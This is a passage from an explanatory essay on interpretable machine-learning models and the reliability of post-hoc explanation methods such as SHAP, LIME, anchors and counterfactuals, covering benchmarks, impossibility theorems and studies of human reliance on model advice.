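Each curve can have any shape, and people read it from a graph. The model in the loan example, 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.4AB, already has this form. It has one term for income and one for income and payment record together, so the lender could publish the model itself.

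In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues published an additive model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma had its own term, so anyone who read the terms could see the surprising link between asthma and a lower risk of death. To find that link in a black box, someone would first have had to explain a prediction for a patient with asthma. Developers can also edit or remove a term in an additive model without retraining it, although removing the asthma term would not supply the missing data on patients with asthma who go without intensive care.

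Additive models have also done well in finance. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

### Why accurate simple models often exist

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

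$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Here 𝓕 is the collection of models under consideration, L is a model's error on the data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is how far a model's error can exceed that of f* and still count as "nearly" as low.

The set of models that perform about equally well can be large because data are limited. If a model gets 85% of 1,000 test cases right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 83% to 87%, so the test gives little reason to prefer it to a model that scored 84%. Neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) often score about the same on a dataset even though they compute very different functions, so there seem to be many good models. The more varied these models are, the more likely it is that a simple model comes close to one of them.

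Rudin offers this as a theory of why simple models often work, not as a proof that one always exists. A thousand image classifiers could be equally accurate, yet none of them might be a short rule list. Developers have to look for a simple model in each case, and the search can be difficult even when one exists.

When a Rashomon set is large, developers must also choose among its models. Two equally accurate rule lists can disagree about the same defendant, which may be grounds for challenging the decision. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* considers how to choose the model that a particular user finds easiest to interpret. The simplicity of the chosen list is not evidence that it describes the causes of crime or disease, because another list might fit the data equally well using different facts.

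Rudin adds that interpreting a model can make the next version more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. Post-hoc explanations can support the same process, as when online workers used LIME's explanations to remove misleading words from a classifier. The grid project is therefore a reason to understand models, which does not necessarily require avoiding black boxes.

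### Boosted trees and foundation models

Rudin compared interpretable models with the neural networks, random forests and boosted trees of the time. Boosted trees are sequences of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Developers now also have tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on huge numbers of tables, usually artificial ones. Given a new table, such a network uses the rows with known answers as examples and predicts the answers for the other rows without further training.

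Sometimes even these models have no advantage. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used an American health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random person who has had a heart attack higher than a random person who hasn't.

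| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |

The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Adding two features that can result from the diagnosis itself, such as having had a chest scan, raised every model's score by about 0.05. The additive model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes. But logistic regression did almost as well as the best model, so these data probably contained few complicated patterns.

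The same study tested how well people can repair a readable model. At one threshold, the additive model detected 89.0% of the heart attacks among men but only 75.4% among women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 4. A gap remained because other features still carried information about sex. Adjusting the baseline for each sex as well reduced it to 1. Boosted trees with separate thresholds for men and women did equally well, so the additive model's advantage was that an auditor could inspect each change.

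A broader benchmark is less favourable to interpretable models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rate models with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. A standard random forest has a rating of 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report the ratings of 99 methods in autumn 2026, including these:

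| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification tasks | 13 regression tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| Best foundation model | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |

These ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the additive model in about 66% of comparisons on classification (predicting a category, such as whether a borrower will default) and 89% on regression (predicting a quantity, such as a price). The best foundation model would beat the additive model at least 97% of the time on both.

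Elo reflects how often a method wins but not by how much. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes another TabArena measure, the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. For classification, the best method's error is 22% lower than the additive model's and 19% lower than LightGBM's. For regression, the figures are 16% and 11%. If the additive model had an AUROC of 0.90, a 22% lower error would mean an AUROC of about 0.92.

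Rudin's claim still roughly holds for classification when the alternative is boosted trees, but interpretable models trail foundation models by more. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that a team committed to an interpretable model could miss out on more accurate models developed later, and the new ratings support this warning. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) suggests that additive models are less accurate on some data because the answer depends mainly on many features acting together.

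The ratings could overstate or understate how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model. TabArena's version of the additive model combines many separately trained ones, which gives people more to read. With default settings, its overall rating drops to 1,192. On the other hand, TabArena draws its test cases from the same source as the training cases, so a model can gain points by learning quirks of that source. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a larger benchmark that includes tests on later data, but none of its 41 methods is an additive model.

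Developers may also have to try several readable models before they can judge how well such models perform. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best on regression tasks. On classification tasks, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would be. A bank that gets poor results from one decision tree has therefore not shown that every readable model would do badly. Trying more of them takes time, and methods that search for very small models take significantly longer to train. Rudin considers this effort worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences, but admits that many organisations have nobody with the necessary training.

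### Images, language and models that others control

All of these comparisons use tables whose columns mean something to people. A photograph has no such columns, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless. For images, Rudin proposes building a readable step into a neural network. For example, a network for identifying birds learns typical parts of each species, such as a blue jay's head or feathers, from its training images. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and chooses the species with the highest weighted total of similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

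The network uses the comparison with prototypes to calculate its prediction, so the comparison cannot conflict with the prediction as a surrogate model can. But ordinary network layers still determine what counts as similar. A bird-watcher can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched them because of their colour, their shape or the blurred leaves behind them.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with much of Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanation but points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. To understand such a model, people have to study its outputs or its internals.

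Many people have no say in which model an organisation uses. A defendant cannot replace COMPAS with a three-rule model, and a hospital that sends scans to a company's server cannot retrain the company's model. Companies profit from keeping their models secret, so Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker law would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Until such laws exist, outsiders can only work with the inputs and outputs they can get.

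The news organisation ProPublica tried to do this with COMPAS by fitting a linear model to the scores. It found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so a linear model could give weight to race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. But the problem was partly a lack of access. If ProPublica could have run COMPAS itself, it could have altered one fact in a record at a time and seen whether the score changed. This would have tested directly for dependence on race, although it would not have settled whether the scores were fair.

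People may struggle to read even an interpretable model. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but the additive model of heart attacks uses 37 features as well as pairs of features. A person can check any one curve, but probably cannot add up all the terms mentally to predict a patient's result. The three rearrest rules are much easier to follow. Benchmarks that classify both kinds of model as "interpretable" therefore don't show part of the trade-off, because a developer may have to give up some readability to get the accuracy of an additive model.

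### Mixed designs

Some designs use a readable model for part of the work and a black box for the rest. In the loan example, the lender could refuse every low earner by rule and use the black box only for high earners. The decisions would stay the same, and the rule would explain half of them exactly. The rule has the same wording as the anchor "low income", but it makes the decision instead of describing the black box's decision, so it cannot be unfaithful.

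Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, train a system to divide cases in this way. It has one linear model for each possible answer, and each gives the case a score. The system accepts answer k if its score is far enough ahead of every other score:

$$w_k^\top x-w_j^\top x\ge\theta_k\quad\text{for every other answer } j$$

Here w is a list of feature weights and θ is the required lead. If no answer has a large enough lead, the system uses the black box's prediction. Rafique and colleagues define the system's transparency as the share of its predictions that come from the linear models. Lowering θ raises transparency but may reduce accuracy. The method needs only the black box's predictions, so a company could use it with a model it had bought.

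The system is designed to use the black box for difficult cases near the boundary between two answers, where linear models make most of their mistakes. The drawback is that borderline applicants often have the best reason to dispute a refusal. A bank could decide 90% of its applications with readable models and still have no exact reasons for the decisions that people question most.

*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) combines an interpretable model that captures the main trends with a black box that refines each prediction. Users who won't accept a black box can ignore the refinement, though the predictions may then be less accurate.

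*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents a foundation model in which only the last step is readable. That step predicts a weighted average of the known answers in the training data. On 55 datasets, the model was about as accurate as existing foundation models. A lender using it could see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but not why the network scored them as similar to the applicant.

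Leonelli proposes that language models leave the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities for how they affect one another. To assess a claim for benefits, a language model would read the documents and suggest values for variables such as income and employment. The Bayesian network would check that the values were consistent and work out whether the person was eligible. Experts could inspect the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge a particular step. Leonelli has not yet built the system, and its weakest point is the translation from text to variables. If the language model misread someone's employment record and the mistake was consistent with the other facts, the network would not detect it, and would draw a valid inference from false information.

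### Where the third premise holds

The premise is strongest for images, sound and free text. Prototype networks and similar designs make part of the calculation visible, but no short model can perform the whole task. The premise also holds in practice for people who must deal with a model that someone else chose, although this is because they have no alternative available, not because an alternative would be worse.

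For tables with meaningful columns, developers should have to show that the premise is true. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) is about using model-agnostic methods, but it recommends starting with simple models and carefully measuring how much a more complex one improves on them. In the heart attack study, the best model's AUROC was only 0.001 higher than the additive model's, which would hardly justify using a black box. In other tasks, especially predicting a quantity, a foundation model may prevent enough mistakes to be worth its opacity.

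A large gain in accuracy from a black box does not by itself show that explanation is needed. An electricity company might forecast tomorrow's demand much better with a black box, but it can check the forecast the next day, and no customer needs to know the reasons for it. The moderate reading depends on cases where readable models perform badly and people also need reasons that testing cannot replace. Good examples are reading a scan from a patient with a very rare disease and making a consequential decision based on a long written file. A loan application with a few dozen meaningful entries usually does not qualify, unless the lender has tried several readable models and found them clearly worse.

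## Whether the explanation is true of the model

Sometimes no readable model can do the task and no test covers the case, such as when a doctor has to read a scan from a patient with a very rare disease. The doctor may then have little besides an explanation for judging whether the black box's prediction makes sense. The explanation can help only if it is true enough of the model, which is the fourth premise.

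An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model does, even if the model is bad, like the classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. An unfaithful explanation that looks sensible does more harm than an absurd one, because nobody has a reason to question it.

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual or estimate an anchor's precision. But running it cannot confirm that a clean payment record "contributed 0.15" to a score, although more computation would make that figure more exact.

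Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, discuss two ways of measuring the faithfulness of feature-importance scores. One compares the scores with the true importance of each feature, which people rarely know in real applications. The other retrains the model without the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much its performance drops. Outsiders usually can't retrain the model, and the retrained model is a different one that may use other features to make up for the missing ones.

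Even knowing the model's formula does not single out one correct explanation. For the one-line loan model, a linear surrogate and SHAP assign different numbers to the payment record, and neither is wrong. Researchers therefore often rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a method gives the same result when run twice and whether several methods agree.

### Running the same method again

Hwang and colleagues used SHAP to explain predictions from five types of model on four datasets. They ran it five times on each prediction, with a new sample of 100 background cases each time, and compared every pair of runs. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset of 45,000 people, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs. If a bank used a single run to tell each refused applicant the main reason, a second run would often have given a different one.

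The problem was much smaller on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, where the feature with the highest average value came first in about 96% to 97% of the runs. The earlier example of a loan refusal with two completely different lists of top factors comes from one of these datasets, so it is real but not typical.

The numbers moved very little. If two features have values of 0.051 and 0.049, a tiny change can swap their ranks, and the person who receives a ranked list sees a different reason. Much of the instability therefore comes from turning close numbers into a ranking. A list that showed the values and marked which differences were too small to matter would mislead fewer people.

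Explanations were generally more stable when the model was confident, as Hwang and colleagues expected. But on the large credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones. A confident prediction can have many small contributions of similar size, and their ranking changes easily.

A method that picks more representative background cases reduced the 42.9% only to 32.0%. Replacing the background data with a few cluster averages made the runs almost identical, but they could still fail to give the answer the user wanted, because SHAP was now comparing the applicant with a different population. In 78% to 90% of comparisons on the large credit dataset, the resulting top-three list differed from the one based on the full training data by more than the study's threshold.

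Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that any method that studies a model through a sample will vary with the sample. That variation is a reason to do more runs rather than give up on the premise, since random error shrinks as the sample grows. But more runs cannot remove the variation that comes from training. On the small datasets, retraining the model with a different random seed usually changed the explanations more than resampling the background did. Each explanation may then be true of its own model, but an applicant who treats it as a fact about lending in general is reading too much into it, because it may depend on the seed used in training.

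### Asking a different method

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, but they still expected the same features to rank highest, in the same order and with the same sign.

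Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use a neural network's gradients. On the COMPAS records, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position, on average. Disagreement tended to be worse with more features and more complex models. But on images, when the two model-agnostic methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, both worked on patches of neighbouring pixels, they shared about 95% of their top patches.

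In a further study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, although nothing in the study showed that it was more faithful.

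Disagreement does not prove that any of these explanations is false, since the methods measure different things. The data scientists were right that the numbers are not comparable, and the same reasoning applies to the rankings. But the finding does undermine the common habit of showing a colleague "the most important features" without saying what kind of importance was measured, because such a claim is too vague to be faithful or unfaithful to the model.

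*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Most methods correctly identify each feature's effect in a linear model, so greater agreement may mean that the model has become simpler. It could also mean that two methods now make the same mistake. The paper takes no position on whether explanations are valuable in general and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. It is reasonable to treat agreement between methods the same way.

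### Inputs that could not occur

Model-agnostic methods test a model on changed inputs, many of which describe people who could not exist. A program that varies height and weight separately will give a medical model inputs for adults who are two metres tall and weigh 40 kilograms. The training data contained nobody like that, so training did not correct the model's predictions for such people, but the explanation still uses those predictions.

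When high income and a clean record always go together, the marginal version of SHAP still evaluates the loan model on high earners with missed payments. It gives the approved applicant 0.25 for income and 0.10 for the record. Now suppose the developers lower the model's score for high earners with missed payments from 0.5 to 0.1. Every real applicant's score stays the same, because none of them has that combination. But SHAP now ranks the record above income, giving 0.20 to the record and 0.15 to income.

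Carrillo and colleagues describe the same distortion in partial dependence plots, which show what a model's average output would be if every person had a given value of one feature. When features are correlated, the average includes people with unlikely combinations of feature values, and the plotted effect can be badly wrong.

Whether this counts as unfaithful depends on the purpose. A developer who expects the link between income and payment records to break in a recession should want to know how the model would treat the new combinations. An applicant who wants to know why the bank treats real people as it does should not have to care about those combinations. Using only realistic combinations avoids this problem but creates another, because a feature the model doesn't use can then get credit for being correlated with one it does.

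### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Suppose an applicant's income has a positive SHAP value. Most people would conclude that a slightly higher income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this conclusion can be as unreliable as a guess.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete (also called efficient) if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's number depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

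In a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If an applicant with an income of £40,000 scores 0.60 and the average score is 0.45, income gets an attribution of 0.15. But two models could produce these same scores even if the score rises with income around £40,000 in one and falls in the other, because their scores at other incomes can keep the average at 0.45. The attribution is the same for both, so it cannot show whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score.

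Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a statistical test between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises here" and "the score falls here". Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis for any model of which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of accepting the second for any model of which that is true. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

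$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The proof generalises the one-feature example. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has that behaviour and receives that attribution, because the attribution also depends on what the model does far from the input.

The theorem requires that a feature can vary continuously around the input and that some baseline data lie outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. The consequences reach beyond loans. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. Without further assumptions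 about the model, the values do not support that conclusion.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside these worst cases, which may be rare in real models. In a family of formulas too simple for the theorem to apply, the sign of the attribution is still wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the images.

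Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. To find out whether a model's output depends on a feature, an analyst can try random values of that feature. As with testing for rare errors, n tries miss a dependence with a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the smallest share of values that would reveal it. The analyst needs some limit on how steep the model can be, since otherwise the output might change only within a range too narrow to hit. One of their examples tests whether a model uses a watermark covering ten pixels. With a known limit on steepness, about 20,000 runs would detect the dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this would not work for a whole photograph. But the method uses only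 inputs and outputs, so the theorem counts against using a general-purpose explanation score to answer a specific question, not against studying a model from the outside.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features. It suggests giving the whole group one number. In the loan example, that number would be the combined contribution of high income and a clean record, so the effect of their interaction would not have to be divided between them.

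### High scores for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values for a different reason. The values can give a feature that cannot affect the decision a higher rank than one that can. This happens even when the values are exact, so better sampling would not help.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses logic to define relevance. It looks for sets of features that guarantee the prediction. If those features keep their values, the model gives the same answer whatever values the others take, and removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. These sets are like anchors with a precision of exactly 1. For example, "low income" is such a set for a refused low earner, whose payment record is therefore irrelevant.

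Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with only four possible inputs. With one choice of numbers, and all four inputs equally likely, the model is:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output to be explained is the 1 in the last row. When the first feature is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second, so only the first is relevant. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only the first is known, 1.25 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are. The first feature adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is zero. The second feature adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25,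 which is the entire difference between the output and the average of 0.75.

To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.72% of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. That figure overstates how common the problem is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Across all combinations of function and input, the problem occurred in about 10%, and an irrelevant feature had the largest Shapley value in fewer than 0.2%.

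*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, described the main types of error, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that they occur in functions with any number of yes-or-no features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies to the objection that the result depends on how one defines an explanation. Most of the examples have only one set of features that guarantees the prediction, so a definition that preferred the smallest set would pick the same one. The paper also acknowledges the objection that Shapley values for a model can be defined in other ways, and says that its definition is well established.

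Marques-Silva and Huang's conclusion that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation is too strong. In the four-row example, zero is the correct value of the quantity SHAP computes. The example does refute the belief, encouraged by some early work on Shapley values, that a feature with a value of zero had no influence. A doctor who used SHAP to decide which test results to ignore could dismiss the only one that mattered.

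Sets that guarantee a prediction would be safer for that purpose, but they are hard to find without looking inside the model. There are usually far too many possible inputs to test, and a single exception among the untested ones would break the guarantee. Programs that efficiently find these sets use the model's structure, such as the branches of a decision tree, so they are not model-agnostic. Someone who can only run the model can only get an anchor with an estimated precision.

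### What an explanation rules out

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether an explanation gives the user any information about the model beyond the prediction. They answer it for gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals on tabular data.

The user starts with background knowledge, represented by a class 𝓕 of possible models, such as all decision trees or all trees with at most five levels of questions. The prediction for an input x₀ rules out every model in 𝓕 that would have given a different output there. The explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have had a different explanation. 𝓕-predict is the set of models left after the prediction, and 𝓕-explain is the set left after both the prediction and the explanation.

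Ruling out a few models is not enough, because the remaining ones might still be able to behave in every way that was possible before. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample S of n other inputs and compare the patterns of predictions that the two sets of models can produce on it. The explanation is informative if

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

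An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which it rules out a pattern of predictions that the prediction alone left open. Otherwise, the explanation is compatible with any behaviour the user could imagine on the new inputs.

The gradient of a linear function is informative. A user who knows that the model is a straight line, and knows its height and slope at one point, knows the whole line. But suppose the model is a straight line with tiny wiggles:

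$$f(x)=0.5x-0.001\sin(2000x)$$

The wiggles never move the output by more than 0.001, so on any graph the model looks like a line with a slope of 0.5. But at x = 0 the wiggle has a slope of −2, so the model's gradient is −1.5. A user who relied on the gradient would think the output falls steeply as x grows, although it rises over any distance that matters. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for models of this type, because wiggles can give it any value. An analyst who measured the slope over a wider range, as LIME can, would get about 0.5, which is more useful here.

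The results for the four methods follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; additive models built from them | Trees of limited depth |
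| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the precision is below 1 | Trees of limited depth; trees of any depth, if the precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions, if it may not be the nearest | Trees of limited depth; all of these functions, if it is the nearest |

SHAP fails for deep trees because its values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can isolate those inputs, set their outputs to produce any required SHAP values, and assign any outputs at all to the other inputs. SHAP also fails for additive models whose feature curves can jump. This is more surprising because SHAP recovers the exact height of each curve at a given point, but when the curve can jump, that height doesn't constrain the curve at the next point. Limiting a tree's depth helps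 because a tree with K levels has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, which restricts how far they can be adjusted to produce particular SHAP values.

We learn more about a model from a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one. A refused applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough does not know what would happen at £46,000. If the bank also guaranteed that no smaller change of any kind would have led to approval, the applicant would know that every input closer to their own leads to refusal. Search programs rarely provide that guarantee, because they stop when they find a close counterfactual.

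Günther and colleagues also prove that if one explanation is uninformative for a class of models, so is any finite number of them. For anchors, the proof assumes that the rules do not overlap. This result conflicts with the common practice of averaging many SHAP values to learn about a model as a whole.

### How much the theorems leave standing

An explanation is "uninformative" in this sense unless it excludes some behaviour with certainty. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 excludes nothing, because for any ten new applicants who satisfy the rule, some possible model has that precision and makes an exception for all ten. The anchor is still very good evidence, though not proof, because if the bank draws ten such applicants at random after the model is fixed, the chance that all ten are exceptions is about one in ten trillion.

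Testing would also fail this strict standard. If the model can be any decision tree, a million correct predictions do not logically rule out a mistake on the next case. People rely on tests because a random sample supports a conclusion about probability. An anchor's precision supports the same kind of conclusion, and Günther and colleagues leave extending their framework to such reasoning for future work. This reply helps SHAP values and gradients less, since neither comes with a measured error rate for the conclusions people draw from it.

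Günther and colleagues accept local explanations as rough guides for exploring data and finding bugs, where a wrong suggestion wastes an hour of someone's time. The researchers who suspected that side markers were misleading the COVID-19 networks did not need a heat map to prove it, because they tested the suspicion by swapping the markers. The theorems are a serious problem when the explanation is the last step, as it is for an applicant who has to decide what to do next and cannot run the model.

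Extra facts about the model can help such a person. Suppose the bank reports that the applicant's score at £45,000 would be 0.70, with approval above 0.6, and guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.02 for each £1,000 of income. The applicant then knows that any income above £40,000 and below £50,000 would also lead to approval if nothing else changes. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this for counterfactuals. They also show that a gradient becomes informative if the user knows it is stable around the input.

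But the extra fact has to suit the method. Gradients need a limit on how fast the slope changes as well as a limit on steepness. Limiting steepness does not exempt SHAP from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, and Létoffé and colleagues constructed smooth models with limited steepness that reproduce the failure in their four-row table. Limiting a tree's depth makes SHAP informative, but its explanations can still mislead. The four-row model is equivalent to a tree with two levels of questions, and SHAP gives zero to the feature that determines the model's output.

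It is also unclear who could supply these facts. No finite number of runs can show that a model's output never jumps between the inputs tested. The developer can build in a limit on how steeply the output changes, or read a tree's depth from its structure, but both require access to the model's internals. An explanation that uses only inputs and outputs may therefore need a guarantee from someone with that access. Whoever gives it must also be honest, because a provider can deliberately make local explanations misleading.

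Günther and colleagues suspect that useful local explanations exist for every input only if the model is already simple. Rudin poses a similar dilemma, as do Afroogh and colleagues, but under Günther and colleagues' version an explanation could still be both reliable and necessary for some models. A model's output can change slowly and predictably with its input even if the model has millions of parameters that nobody could read.

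Real models may be simpler than the theorems allow for. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that this is why gradients and LIME did well on some tabular datasets. But a formal limit on complexity can be too loose to make an explanation useful. A boosted model that adds up 500 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 3,000. Because its depth is limited, SHAP is technically informative for such a model, but the explanation may exclude almost nothing. No attribution method beat guessing on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, so there is little sign that trained image networks are simple enough.

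The fourth premise is therefore much safer for claims about particular inputs than for importance scores. If one blood measurement appears to drive a prediction of kidney failure, a doctor can replace it with a normal value and run the model again. If the prediction changes, it depended on that measurement, even if the measurement's SHAP value was zero. If the changed record no longer resembles any real patient, the doctor should also adjust the related measurements and run the model again.

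## Whether explanations help people rely on a model wisely

A doctor who can change a blood measurement and rerun the model can check an explanation, but most people who use a model's advice cannot experiment with it. They see a prediction, sometimes with a list of weights or a highlighted image, and have to decide whether to follow the prediction. The fifth premise is that an explanation helps them decide well. Researchers can test this claim about human behaviour by giving some people the prediction with an explanation and others only the prediction.

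### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Some studies measure how much people say they trust the model. Others measure how well people tell its good advice from its bad advice, or how often their final decisions are right. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others.

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications, then sees a model's advice on each one and may change the decision. The first judgements turn out like this:

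| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 50 | 10 |
| Officer wrong at first | 20 | 20 |

The officer alone gets 60 right and the model gets 70. They disagree in 30 cases, and an officer who always knew which of them was right would reach 80. Suppose that with the advice alone, the officer switches in half of the 20 cases where switching is right and keeps the original decision in half of the 10 where keeping it is right. That makes 65 correct decisions. If an explanation then persuades the officer to accept all of the advice, the total rises to 70, but the officer no longer catches any of the model's mistakes, so the bank would do just as well using the model alone.

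Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that would reveal the problem. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they were wrong and the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the model is wrong. In the example, the explanation raises the first from 50% to 100% and lowers the second from 50% to 0%. Of the 22 papers on appropriate reliance that they reviewed, ten used the first measure and nine used the second.

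### Explanations and reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 (0.204 or 0.196, depending on the statistical model) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The result is about explainability in general, because 30 of the studies used model-agnostic methods such as SHAP and LIME, and 25 used interpretable models.

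Other things can matter more than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations did little to change how residents felt about the tool. They trusted it mostly because they believed researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it.

Even a much higher correlation would not show that explanations help people. If explanations raised trust in good and bad models equally, the correlation would still be positive, and people with bad models would be worse off. Less trust can also be an improvement. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports that after clinicians used a model to estimate gestational age from scans, their average comfort with using such models in practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 on a five-point scale. Whether their increased caution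 was justified depends on how good the model was, which a comfort rating does not measure.

High ratings for an explanation also don't guarantee that people will make better decisions with it. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people received counterfactual images, LIME explanations or explanations from a method that uses a network's internals. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

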